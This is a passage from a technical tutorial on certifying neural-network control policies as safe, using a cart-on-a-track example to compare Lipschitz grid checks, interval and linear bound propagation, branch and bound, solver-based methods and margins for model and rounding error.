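In the running example, f(x, u) = x + u and h(x) = |x| − 1 both have Lipschitz constant 1, and policy A has constant 0.2. Composition therefore gives K = 1.2, although the true constant is 0.8. A cart that starts 0.1 farther to the right is pushed 0.02 farther to the left, so the next states differ by 0.08, but the formula adds the two amounts instead of subtracting them. This raises the margin from 0.04 to 0.06, which policy A still meets. The overestimate is larger for a policy that corrects more strongly. If u = −x, the cart moves to the middle in one step from any state, so F is zero everywhere and its true constant is 0, while composition gives 2.

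The same loss occurs when g contains both h(F(x)) and h(x). For policy A with η = 0.5, g simplifies to 0.3|x| − 0.5, with a slope of 0.3. The denominator in the formula of Mulagaleti and Del Prete corresponds to a slope of 1.3 in this case. Where possible, it pays to simplify g before bounding it. (All of this assumes exact dynamics. A learned model needs an additional margin for its error, which a later section covers.)

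The certificate's own steepness also matters. Badings and colleagues study a certificate V that is at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe ones, and that falls on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. If such a V exists, then with probability at least ρ the system reaches the goal without passing through an unsafe state. For ρ = 99.9999%, V has to rise from 1 to a million between the starting states and the unsafe ones. If these are a distance of 1 apart, the Lipschitz constant L_V is at least 999,999. Badings and colleagues take the logarithm of the conditions, so the new certificate only has to rise from 0 to 13.8. They also weight the coordinates to get tighter bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. Together, these two changes let them verify probabilities of up to 99.9999%.

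Multiplying a certificate by a small number does not have this effect. Dividing h by ten, for example, divides both L and the slack by ten, so the allowed cover radius stays the same.

### Bounding the constant of a neural network

The policy and the certificate are usually neural networks, so their Lipschitz constants also need bounds. In a standard network, each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU. The matrix can stretch a vector by at most a factor of its largest singular value (its spectral norm), and ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, and it takes almost no time to compute.

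Multiplying the steps' Lipschitz constants can also give an extremely loose bound. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a two-step example, y = ReLU(1000x) followed by z = ReLU(−1000y). The product of the constants is a million, but y is never negative, so z is always zero and the true constant is zero. They also cite published networks for which the product was too large by factors from 100 to more than 10²⁰.

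Policy B's bump is a milder case. Its three ReLU units have input weights 1, 1 and 1, with norm √3, and output weights 12.5, −25 and 12.5, with norm 12.5√6. The product of the two norms is 53, about four times the bump's true slope of 12.5. Adding the 0.8 from the rest of F gives a bound of about 54. Certifying policy C with that bound would require a uniform grid of about 270 states instead of 67.

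Semidefinite programming, a kind of optimisation over matrices, gives a tighter bound. The best-known method, LipSDP, uses the fact that the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. If the input to a unit changes by Δz and its output by Δa, then Δa lies between 0 and Δz, so Δa(Δa − Δz) ≤ 0. LipSDP gives each unit's inequality a nonnegative weight and adds up the weighted inequalities. It then looks for the smallest L for which the sum implies that the network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input. A standard solver can handle this requirement as a condition on one large matrix.

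Knowing that a unit's output moves in the same direction as its input gives a tighter bound on the Lipschitz constant. For the function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), adding the sizes of the two slopes gives a bound of 5. Kuang and colleagues show that this kind of slope information lowers the bound to 3. The true constant is 1, because both units switch on at the same point.

The remaining gap arises because these methods ignore the biases. The weights of policy B's bump would produce a slope of 25 if the first and third units were on while the second was off. The actual biases prevent this, since the second unit always switches on before the third. But a method that ignores the biases must allow for this case, so it can't give a bound below 25. Kuang and colleagues construct networks in which changing only the biases moves the true Lipschitz constant from zero to roughly the product bound.

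LipSDP is slow for deep networks because its matrix grows with depth. ECLipsE instead solves a sequence of small problems, one per layer, and *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes its bounds as nearly as tight as LipSDP's. Other researchers found counterexamples to a version of LipSDP that uses a full matrix of weights, so *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) restricts that matrix to be diagonal. A certifier who uses an implementation of LipSDP should check which version it contains.

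Kuang and colleagues compared the methods on a three-layer network with 100 units per layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The product of norms gave a Lipschitz bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE gave 17.88 after 4 minutes and 46 seconds. They also tried a faster way to improve the product of norms. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input weights by a positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number changes the product of norms but not the function. Searching for the best such scaling gave 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

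The slower method is usually worth using for a grid check, because the certifier computes L only once, while an overestimate adds states to every grid. Raising the estimate by a factor of 1.5, the ratio of 26.78 to 17.88, multiplies the number of states by about 5 in four dimensions and about 11 in six.

The Lipschitz constant can also be computed exactly for some networks. LipMIP does this for ReLU networks by using integer programming to find the steepest linear piece in a bounded region. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes this method as considerably more computationally demanding. The exact problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast on every network.

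### Local bounds

If a single L is used for the whole region, the steepest part of g sets the margin required at every state. Policy B has a slope of 13.3 only between 0.91 and 0.95, and its Lipschitz constant from −1 to 0.91 is 0.8. The lemma applies to each part of the region separately, so each part can have its own L and τ. For policy C, checking 19 states with τ = 0.05 and L = 0.8 certifies the track from −1 to 0.9, and checking four states with τ = 0.0125 and L = 13.3 certifies the rest. This takes 23 states in total, compared with 67 for a uniform grid.

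Local bounds also help near the target of a Lyapunov function. In the earlier example with V(x) = x², the slope of the decrease is at most 0.72(|x| + τ) within τ of a checked state x. With this bound in place of 0.72, the check at τ = 0.05 succeeds for |x| above 0.137 instead of 0.316. The uncertified zone then shrinks in proportion to τ.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes local Lipschitz bounds for neural networks. Within a small region, the input of each unit stays in a limited range. A ReLU unit has slope 1 if it is on throughout the region and slope 0 if it is off throughout. The method finds these input ranges layer by layer and uses them to narrow the slope limits in the semidefinite program. It therefore takes into account the biases, which determine where each unit switches on. The results are strict upper bounds, and for very small regions they approach the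 norm of the exact gradient at the centre. The method helps less on large regions, where most units may be either on or off. Each region also needs its own bound, which adds computation, so a certifier has to weigh the number of regions against the number of grid states each one eliminates.

### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

The alternative is to fix L before training. Wei and colleagues use networks whose hidden layers can't increase distances, whatever parameter values training produces. They test three constructions. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm. Orthogonal layers use matrices whose singular values all equal 1. Sandwich layers place matrices on both sides of the activation function and constrain them jointly. Multiplying the input and the output by √γ then gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

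This removes the need to find a bound afterwards, but it limits what the network can represent. The choice of construction made a difference for an inverted pendulum, where Wei and colleagues verified an invariant region that covered 74% of the state space with sandwich layers, 61% with orthogonal layers and 60% with spectral normalisation. For a cart with a pole, the three were nearly equal, at a little over 5%.

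A built-in Lipschitz constant makes L easy to find but not necessarily small. In principle, a Lyapunov function can be scaled down to reduce its constant and still be valid, but a controller has to respond strongly enough to stabilise the system, which limits how small its constant can be. Wei and colleagues set the controller's constant to 38 for the pendulum and 84 for the cart with a pole, to match or slightly exceed the gain of a standard linear controller.

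Kuang and colleagues argue that the simple product of norms can serve the same purpose if the network suits it. They replace ReLU with paired sine and cosine functions, which remove some causes of looseness, and train with a limit on the product. In classification, this gave a lower loss than the more elaborate constructions, including sandwich layers, at most of the limits they tested. They did not test it on control problems.

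Wei and colleagues also measured how far a Lipschitz bound alone can take the check. Their verifier covers the region with boxes, evaluates the condition at the centre of each and subtracts a margin of L times half the diagonal, as in the lemma. It splits any box that fails. They compared this with a version that also uses the gradient at the centre and bounds on the second and third derivatives. Both ran on a graphics processor:

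| System | State variables | Lipschitz margin only | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.17 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | over 4 hours | 13 s |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | 9.5 hours |

The times are for checking that V decreases, with two-layer networks for V. The plain margin is faster with two state variables because each box takes less work, but it did not finish within four hours with four. It also did not finish the simpler check that V is positive in that time, although this check does not involve the controller or its large constant. The same check took 0.35 seconds with derivatives.

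The difference comes from how quickly the error shrinks. The lemma allows for a change of Lτ in every direction, so halving the box's width halves the allowance. A gradient at the centre accounts for most of the actual change, and the remaining error is proportional to τ². Reducing the error from 1 to 10⁻⁶ then takes boxes a thousand times narrower, instead of a million times. In four dimensions, the worst case is 10¹² boxes instead of 10²⁴, although splitting only the boxes that fail avoids most of them.

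## Bounding the condition over whole cells of the state space

A Lipschitz check evaluates g at one state in each cell and then allows for the steepest change that L permits. A verifier can instead use the formulas for the policy and the dynamics to compute a sound upper bound on g, meaning one that g never exceeds anywhere in the cell. If that bound is at most zero, the whole cell passes. The bound may be loose, but most of the effort goes into making it tight enough with an acceptable amount of computation.

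### Interval arithmetic by hand

The simplest method, *interval arithmetic*, replaces each number in a calculation with a range. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and multiplying [a, b] by a negative number k gives [kb, ka]. Since relu(z) = max(0, z) never decreases, it maps [a, b] to [relu(a), relu(b)]. In the running example, g(x) ≤ 0 means that F(x) lies between −1 and 1, so the verifier must compute a range for F.

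Policy B has the closed-loop map

F(x) = 0.8x + 12.5[relu(x − 0.91) − 2 relu(x − 0.95) + relu(x − 0.99)].

On the cell [−1, 0.9], the inputs to all three units are negative, so their outputs are zero and F(x) lies in [−0.8, 0.72]. One calculation certifies 95% of the track, for which the Lipschitz check needed 19 states. On the cell [0.9, 1] the terms have these ranges:

| Term | Range on [0.9, 1] |
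|---|---|
| 0.8x | [0.72, 0.80] |
| relu(x − 0.91) | [0, 0.09] |
| relu(x − 0.95) | [0, 0.05] |
| relu(x − 0.99) | [0, 0.01] |

To compute an upper bound on F, the verifier uses the largest value of every term except relu(x − 0.95), which is subtracted, so it uses the smallest value there. This gives 0.8 + 12.5(0.09 − 0 + 0.01) = 2.05, which is above 1, so the cell does not pass. This doesn't show that policy B is unsafe, because policy C, the safe policy with the bump turned upside down, gets the same upper bound.

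The verifier therefore splits the cell in the middle and evaluates F at the new boundary. F(0.95) is 1.26, so the state 0.95 is a counterexample. Interval arithmetic can also prove that every state in a cell is unsafe. On [0.94, 0.95], F is at least 0.752 + 12.5 × 0.03 = 1.127, so the cart leaves the track from every state in that cell.

For policy C, the verifier keeps halving the cells that fail. It ends with five cells between 0.9 and 1 that all pass, so six cells certify the whole track.

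The bound of 2.05 is above policy B's true maximum of 1.26 because interval arithmetic doesn't account for all three units depending on the same x. The first unit reaches 0.09 only at x = 1, where the second is 0.05, not 0. Bounding the state x and the action u separately loses their dependence in the same way. Under policy A, it gives [−1.2, 1.2] for the next state instead of [−0.8, 0.8], just as composing Lipschitz constants gave 1.2 instead of 0.8.

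Repeating this calculation for later steps loosens the bound further. After ten steps, the computed range is about ±6.2, while the real cart is within 0.11 of the middle. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this compounding a fundamental challenge in analysing feedback loops that contain neural networks. An invariance check avoids the problem because it covers only one step.

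### Linear bounds and the backward pass

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of the state x by bounding each quantity with two linear functions of x instead of two numbers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN, a widely used verifier, does this for control problems.

In a ReLU network, only the ReLU units are nonlinear. Suppose that a unit's input z stays within [l, u] on the cell. If u ≤ 0, its output is 0, and if l ≥ 0, its output is z. Otherwise,

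αz ≤ relu(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

for any α between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u], and the graph bends downward between them, so it never rises above the line.

To bound the network's output from above, the verifier works backward from the output to the state:

1. Find a range [l, u] for the input of each unit.
2. Write the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last layer.
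3. Replace each unit with its upper line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its lower line if the weight is negative.
4. Each unit's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. Substitute that sum and collect terms.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until only the state is left. The result is a bound of the form a·x + b.
6. Maximise this over the cell. For each coordinate, take the upper end of the cell if its coefficient in a is positive and the lower end if it is negative.

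Li and colleagues get the tightest ranges for step 1 by running the same procedure with each unit as the output. One backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

Take policy C on the cell [0.9, 1]:

F(x) = 0.8x − 12.5 relu(x − 0.91) + 25 relu(x − 0.95) − 12.5 relu(x − 0.99).

The unit relu(x − 0.95) has a positive weight, and its input lies in [−0.05, 0.05], so its upper line is 0.5(x − 0.9). The other two have negative weights and need lower lines. Since relu(x − 0.91) is on for most of the cell, a sensible choice is α = 1, which gives x − 0.91. The last unit is off for most of the cell, so α = 0 gives 0. Adding everything up,

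F(x) ≤ 0.8x − 12.5(x − 0.91) + 12.5(x − 0.9) = 0.8x + 0.125.

This is at most 0.925. A similar calculation shows that F is at least 0.095, so the cell passes. Interval arithmetic needed five cells here.

The choice of α can greatly affect the bound. For policy B on the same cell, the unit relu(x − 0.95) has the negative weight. With α = 0 for that unit, the upper bound is 2.05, no better than interval arithmetic, and with α = 1 it is 1.97. The best choice, α = 0.532, gives 1.385. One component of α,β-CROWN searches for good values of α.

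Other operations have linear bounds too. For a product xy with x ≥ l₁ and y ≥ l₂, the inequality (x − l₁)(y − l₂) ≥ 0 expands to

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂,

and the other ends of the ranges give three similar inequalities. For a sine, the verifier uses tangents and chords. It can therefore treat the policy, the dynamics and the certificate as one long calculation and bound the result as a whole. For policy A, the backward pass combines x and −0.2x into 0.8x, and nothing is lost.

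The conditions for continuous-time certificates also involve the gradient of h or V, because they constrain a rate of change. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* extends linear bound propagation to these gradients. It replaces the dynamics on each cell with a first-order Taylor expansion plus a proven bound on the remainder, then uses the product inequalities to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics.

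### Falsify, bound, split

A full run of α,β-CROWN usually has three stages. Li and colleagues put the search for a counterexample first because finding one makes further work unnecessary. The program starts from many states at once, moves each in the direction that increases the violation, and returns any state that leaves the region. On policy B, this search would normally end the run within moments.

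If the search finds nothing, the program computes one bound for the whole region. If this is inconclusive, *branch and bound* begins. The program keeps a list of unproved cells, bounds a batch of them, removes those that pass and halves the rest. It also searches the smaller cells for counterexamples, which may now be easier to find. There are three possible outcomes:

- **Verified:** the list is empty, so the condition holds on the whole region.
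- **Falsified:** the program has found a state where the condition fails.
- **Unknown:** the time or memory ran out first.

An unknown result is not evidence that the policy is unsafe. With more time or a tighter bound, the certifier may find a proof.

Here is branch and bound on policy C, starting from the whole track. The slope α is 1 for a unit that is on for more than half of the cell and 0 otherwise. The number after each cell is the upper bound on F. Every cell that passes has a lower bound above −1.

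| Round | Cells that pass | Cell to split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | [−1, 1]: 2.05 |
| 2 | [−1, 0]: 0 | [0, 1]: 2.05 |
| 3 | [0, 0.5]: 0.40 | [0.5, 1]: 2.05 |
| 4 | [0.5, 0.75]: 0.60 | [0.75, 1]: 2.05 |
| 5 | [0.75, 0.875]: 0.70 | [0.875, 1]: 1.14 |
| 6 | [0.875, 0.9375]: 0.75 and [0.9375, 1]: 0.925 | none |

The program computes 11 bounds and certifies the track with six cells. It does not need the bump's location as input, because the cells away from the bump pass early.

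With several state variables, the program also has to choose which side of a cell to halve. It can halve the longest side, or the side along which the linear bound changes most, which has the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − lᵢ). Li and colleagues often prefer the second rule, although it does not always help. The program can also split on a ReLU unit instead of splitting the cell, treating the "on" and "off" cases separately so that the unit is exactly linear in each.

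Graphics processors suit this work because the cells don't depend on one another. Li and colleagues report that one processor can handle tens of thousands of cells at a time. But the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for a Lipschitz grid.

### Checking a curved safe set inside a box

Cells are boxes, but the set to be proved invariant usually has a curved boundary, such as V(x) = ρ. Enclosing the set in a box and requiring the condition on the whole box is sound but often too strict. For instance, Policy B fails the condition on [−1, 1] although it keeps the cart inside [−0.9, 0.9].

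Li and colleagues instead rewrite the condition as an implication. Let B be the box, and let S be the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ. The requirement "if x is in S, the condition holds at x" is the same as "x is outside S, or the condition holds at x". For a Lyapunov function, the verifier checks that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or [V(F(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and F(x) is in B],

with a constant κ between 0 and 1. This makes S invariant, since at any x in S the part in brackets must hold, which puts F(x) in B with V(F(x)) < ρ. The requirement that F(x) stay in B is necessary because V may also be below ρ at states outside the box, where nobody has checked the condition.

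A cell passes if the verifier can prove either alternative for the whole cell. For policy B, let S be the states with |x| < 0.9, and require that |x| ≥ 0.9 or |F(x)| < 0.9. The cells [−1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1] pass because they lie outside S. The cell [−0.9, 0.9] passes because |F(x)| is at most 0.72 there. Three cells are enough, and the bump has no effect on the result.

In higher dimensions, many cells straddle the boundary of S. If neither alternative holds for the whole of such a cell, the verifier has to split it. In continuous time, the verifier must also show that wherever S touches a face of the box, the system does not move outward through that face.

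### Solvers and exact methods

Several other methods can check a region. They differ in the functions they accept and in what a failed check means.

| Method | Functions it accepts | Meaning of a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds with splitting | Networks and dynamics built from common operations | Unsafe if there is a counterexample, otherwise not proved |
| Solver for real arithmetic | Polynomials, exponentials, trigonometric functions and their combinations | Unsafe or within the tolerance of being unsafe; not proved if time runs out |
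| Mixed-integer program | Piecewise linear functions, such as ReLU networks with linear dynamics | Unsafe; not proved if time runs out |
| Listing all linear pieces | Piecewise linear functions | Unsafe; not proved if time runs out |
| Sum-of-squares program | Polynomials | Not proved |
| Corner check | Policies that are affine on a buffer region, with nearly affine dynamics | Not proved |

An SMT solver for real arithmetic, like the one Abate and colleagues used to find counterexamples to their Lyapunov functions, can check whether any state in the region has g(x) > 0. If it proves that there is none, the condition holds throughout the region. No algorithm can answer every such question exactly when the formulas contain functions such as sines, so the solver dReal works with a tolerance δ. It either proves that no state has g(x) > 0 or reports that some state has g(x) > −δ. A safe policy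 with little slack can trigger the second answer, so the certifier should evaluate g at the state that the solver returns to check whether that state violates the condition.

A tolerance can also loosen the condition. The branch-and-bound program of Wei and colleagues computes upper and lower bounds on the worst value of g(x). It reports success when the bounds are within δ of each other, unless they already prove a violation. Success can therefore mean g(x) ≤ δ instead of g(x) ≤ 0. A certifier who needs the exact condition can check g(x) + δ ≤ 0. One Lyapunov example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues lets the decrease condition fail by up to a millionth.

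The annual competition for neural network verifiers had to change its rules because of such tolerances. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance. One tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample counts against another tool's proof only if it meets the original specification exactly when the organisers run the network. (Rounding errors inside the verifiers are a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

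**Mixed-integer programs.** For a ReLU unit with input z in [l, u] and output a, where l < 0 < u, the certifier adds a variable s that can only be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u·s, a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

The constraints force a = 0 when s = 0 and a = z when s = 1. A solver can then maximise g exactly, provided that the dynamics and the certificate are also piecewise linear. For policy B, it would find that F has a maximum of 1.26 at x = 0.95. Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 and then eliminating it gives the upper line from linear bound propagation, so that method is a relaxation of this one. Everett notes that the exact problem is NP-complete and often too slow to solve for networks of a reasonable size. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks and gets tight values of l and u from linear bounds.

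**Listing the linear pieces.** On each linear piece of a bounded region, a ReLU network takes its largest value at a corner. Policy B has four pieces on the track, with corners at −1, 0.91, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. F takes the values −0.8, 0.728, 1.26, 0.792 and 0.8 there, so five evaluations are enough to check the condition over the whole track. The test that Ren and colleagues applied to 24 barrier functions also uses the linear pieces, but only those that the boundary of the safe set crosses. The number of pieces can grow very quickly with network size and the number of state variables.

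**Sum-of-squares programs.** If a polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, it can't be negative anywhere. Under policy A with V(x) = x², the decrease in V is 0.36x², which is the square of 0.6x, so V never increases. For larger polynomials, semidefinite programming can search for such a decomposition. But some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so a failed search does not show that the condition is false. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* notes that the method generally needs the dynamics, control inputs and barrier function to be polynomial, and that the user has to choose suitable terms for the barrier function. For one of its test systems, which has only two state variables, earlier work reports that no barrier function of this type exists below degree 6. A ReLU policy is not a polynomial, so the method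 doesn't apply to it directly.

### Policies that need checking only at the corners

An engineer can train a policy that is easy to verify instead of verifying an arbitrary one. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) does this for a single linear constraint c·x ≤ d in continuous time. It defines a buffer region just inside the limit, where d − r ≤ c·x ≤ d, and makes the policy affine (linear plus a constant) there. During training, an extra bias in each layer keeps every ReLU unit either on or off throughout the buffer. The finished policy is an ordinary network and takes no longer to run.

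The guarantee needs a number ε that measures how far the dynamics are from affine. For some affine function of the state and the action, the rate of change of c·x must differ from that function by at most ε everywhere in the buffer and for every allowed action. The theorem then asks for one inequality at each corner v of the buffer:

(rate of change of c·x at v under the policy) ≤ −2ε.

If this holds at all the corners, no trajectory that starts below the limit can cross it while it stays in the region under study. The factor of 2 is needed because the approximation error, ε, is counted twice. At each corner, the affine approximation is at most −2ε + ε = −ε. Because the policy is affine as well, the approximation at any state in the buffer is a weighted average of its values at the corners, so it is also at most −ε. The true rate at that state is therefore at most −ε + ε = 0. This means c·x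 can't increase inside the buffer, which a trajectory has to cross to reach the limit.

If the policy in the running example were affine on [0.9, 1], it could not have a bump between the two ends, so checking the ends would be enough. But the cart moves in discrete steps, and a long step could jump over the buffer, which can't happen in continuous time. A discrete-time version would have to bound the length of a step.

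The method also requires the action to affect the rate of change of c·x directly, which rules out a position limit if the policy sets the acceleration, as with the cart and pole in the first section. A box-shaped buffer with n state variables has 2ⁿ corners, which is still only 256 for n = 8. Finding a valid ε is harder. Bouvier and colleagues treat the dynamics as a black box and suggest estimating ε numerically, for example by fitting an affine model to data. Like a Lipschitz constant estimated from sampled slopes, this estimate can be too low, in which case passing the corner check doesn't guarantee safety. A policy that fails the check with a valid ε may still be safe, because the true rate could be negative throughout the buffer by a margin smaller than 2ε.

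### State dimensions, network sizes and run times in 2025 and 2026

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, from November 2025, tested linear bounds on six systems with two to four state variables. The barrier functions were tanh networks. On two of them, both with two hidden layers of 64 units, dReal also finished:

| Hidden layers | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
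|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not run |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 min | not run |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster on the first two, even on an old consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The regions were triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents instead of boxes. The largest network had about 66,000 parameters and needed under 10,000 regions, while a much smaller network needed over three million. The system and the shape of the barrier function can therefore matter more than the size of the network.

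For the two systems with a control input, the check establishes only control invariance. Verifying a trained policy requires substituting π(x) for the action, which adds another network to the calculation.

Wei and colleagues, whose July 2026 paper does include the learned controller, went up to eight state variables. The earlier comparison of their program with a plain Lipschitz margin left out the other verifiers they tested. These are the times for checking that V decreases, with a two-layer network for V:

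| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 989 s | 4.4 s | 0.71 s |
| Cart with pole | 4 | over 4 hours | numerical error | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | over 6 hours | numerical error | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 hours | internal error | 9.5 hours |

On the pendulum, dReal finished only two of four runs within an hour. The errors in the α,β-CROWN column are software failures, so they are weak evidence of how fast linear bounds would be on these systems. On the simpler check that V is positive, α,β-CROWN finished every time. It took 14 seconds for the quadrotor, compared with 0.8 seconds for Wei and colleagues' program, and 11 seconds for the arm, compared with 9 seconds for theirs.

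Going from six to eight variables multiplied the time by 68. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, but at a similar rate a ten-variable system would take almost four weeks. Choosing a certificate V with half the Lipschitz bound cut the check for the arm from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Wei and colleagues caution against flattening V too much, because the same tolerance δ becomes larger relative to the values it applies to.

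The 2026 verification competition, which α,β-CROWN won, includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 2,000 times as many as the largest barrier function above. For this benchmark, the tools only have to show that small changes to the pixels of a given image do not change its label. Many ReLU units may stay on or off throughout such a small region, so the bounds can be tight without much splitting. A controller's invariant set may span the whole working range of every state variable, so the classifier results do not indicate how large a policy one can verify over a full state space.

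The competition also includes a control benchmark, where the task is to determine whether a Lyapunov condition holds for a planar quadrotor with a neural network controller. To avoid trigonometric functions, the benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof on this benchmark applies to the quadrotor only if someone also bounds the difference between the approximation and the real dynamics.

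## Adding margins for model error and representation error

The checks described so far treat the formulas for the dynamics and the policy as exact. But the dynamics formula only approximates a physical machine, and the policy that runs on the machine may be a compressed copy of the one that passed the check. In both cases, the certifier has to bound the difference at every state in the region. The quadrotor benchmark is one example of this problem.

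### From the approximation to the real system

Let g be the condition for the real system and ĝ the version that the certifier can evaluate. Suppose that |g(x) − ĝ(x)| ≤ ε for every x in S. Then:

If ĝ(x) ≤ −ε at every x in S, then g(x) ≤ 0 at every x in S.

If ĝ(x) ≤ −ε, then g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + ε ≤ 0, so x satisfies the constraint in the real system. If ĝ(x) > ε, x is a counterexample for the real system too. If ĝ(x) lies between −ε and ε, the approximation is too coarse to show whether x satisfies the constraint.

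The bound ε has to hold at every state. Suppose a certifier checks policy A while the cart runs policy B. If the certifier compared the two policies only at the 21 grid states, they would find no difference, set ε to zero and certify a cart that leaves the track. The true ε is 0.5, the height of the bump, and with that value they would not certify the cart.

Errors in the dynamics and the policy affect g through the next state. If the model mispredicts the next state by at most e, then h(F(x)) changes by at most L_h e, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. An error in the action is multiplied first by the rate at which the next state changes with the action, and then by L_h. For the cart, both factors are 1.

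Replacing the certificate h with an approximation with error ε_h affects both terms of h(F(x)) − (1 − η)h(x), so ε becomes (2 − η)ε_h. The error bound must hold at the next states as well as in S. A certifier can usually avoid needing a margin for the certificate by using the network itself as the certificate and checking that it is positive at every unsafe state, because the network is then no longer an approximation of another function.

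Nobody can choose the system's dynamics, but they can be approximated. *Neural Abstractions* (2023) replaces the dynamics f of a known but complicated continuous-time system with a ReLU network N that verifiers handle more easily. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025) states the requirement as ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the region, where the norm is the largest difference in any coordinate. The verifier checks N plus a disturbance that may take any value up to ε at any moment. One of these disturbances reproduces f exactly, so the trajectories checked include those of the real system. If all of them are safe, so is the real system. *Neural Abstractions* notes that the real system may be safe even if some of them are not, because the disturbance also allows trajectories that the real system never follows.

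### Why a small training error gives no ε

Training a model usually minimises its mean squared error. If policy A's closed-loop map is used as a model of policy B's, the mean squared error over the whole track is 0.0033, and its square root is 0.058. A certifier who used 0.058 as ε would accept policy B because 0.058 is below the slack of 0.2, even though the largest error is 0.5. Making the bump a hundred times narrower would lower the mean squared error to 0.000033 without changing the largest error.

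A limit on how fast the error can change rules out such narrow bumps. If the error has Lipschitz constant L and reaches E somewhere, it must stay large nearby. On a track of length 2, this adds at least E³/(3L) to the mean squared error, or half as much if the peak is at an edge. A mean squared error of m therefore implies E ≤ (6Lm)^(1/3). For the bump, where L is 12.5, this gives a bound of 0.63, not far above the actual peak of 0.5.

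The conversion from mean squared error to maximum error gets much worse in higher dimensions. With n state variables, a peak of height E fills a volume proportional to (E/L)ⁿ, so its contribution to the mean squared error is proportional to E^(n+2). Lowering the guaranteed maximum by a factor of ten therefore requires a mean squared error a thousand times smaller for one variable and a hundred million times smaller for six. The value of m must also be the true average over the region, and the value in a training log is only an estimate of it.

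It is better to bound the largest error directly. If both functions have formulas, as with a policy and its compressed copy, the requirement |π(x) − π̂(x)| ≤ ε must hold at every state, so we can check it with the grid and cell methods from the previous sections. CARe, described earlier, uses a solver for this kind of check.

For a physical machine, engineers may know a range for each uncertain parameter. Suppose the cart's motor delivers between 75% and 125% of the shift the policy commands. Policy A never commands a shift larger than 0.2, so the next state differs from the model's prediction by at most 0.05. If the dynamics are unknown, the bound has to come from measurements and an assumption about how the dynamics behave between the measured points.

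### A margin budget for policy A

Suppose that the cart has this motor and that its processor can only command shifts in multiples of 0.1. Rounding policy A's action to the nearest multiple changes it by at most 0.05. The rounded policy jumps from one value to another, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the grid lemma does not apply to it. But the certifier can run the grid check on the smooth policy and pay for the rounding separately:

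g(x) ≤ ĝ(x) + ε ≤ ĝ(xᵢ) + Lτ + ε,

where xᵢ is the nearest checked state and L is the Lipschitz constant of ĝ, the function that the certifier evaluates.

| Use of the slack | Margin | Slack left |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A at the worst grid state | – | 0.20 |
| Grid with L = 0.8 and τ = 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Model error from the motor | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Compressed policy | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The real cart therefore stays at least 0.06 inside the track. The certifier could use this spare margin to allow for small pushes or a coarser grid. With 0.1 available for the grid, τ can rise to 0.125, and nine states are enough.

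Adding the margins is safe but pessimistic, because the worst model error and the worst representation error rarely occur at the same state. The real cart's worst next state is 0.85, which it reaches from the edge with the motor at its weakest. The rounding error is zero at the edge, so the true slack is 0.15.

When the error varies strongly between states, a separate ε for each state wastes less slack. The bump in policy C commands a shift of −0.69 at x = 0.95, so the motor error there can reach 0.17. Subtracting a margin of 0.17 at every state would leave less than 0.03 for the grid at the edge, where the slack is only 0.2. But the motor error at the edge is 0.05, and the slack at x = 0.95 is 0.74. With a separate margin for each state, the rule becomes ĝ(x) ≤ −ε(x), and a grid check has to use the Lipschitz constant of ĝ + ε.

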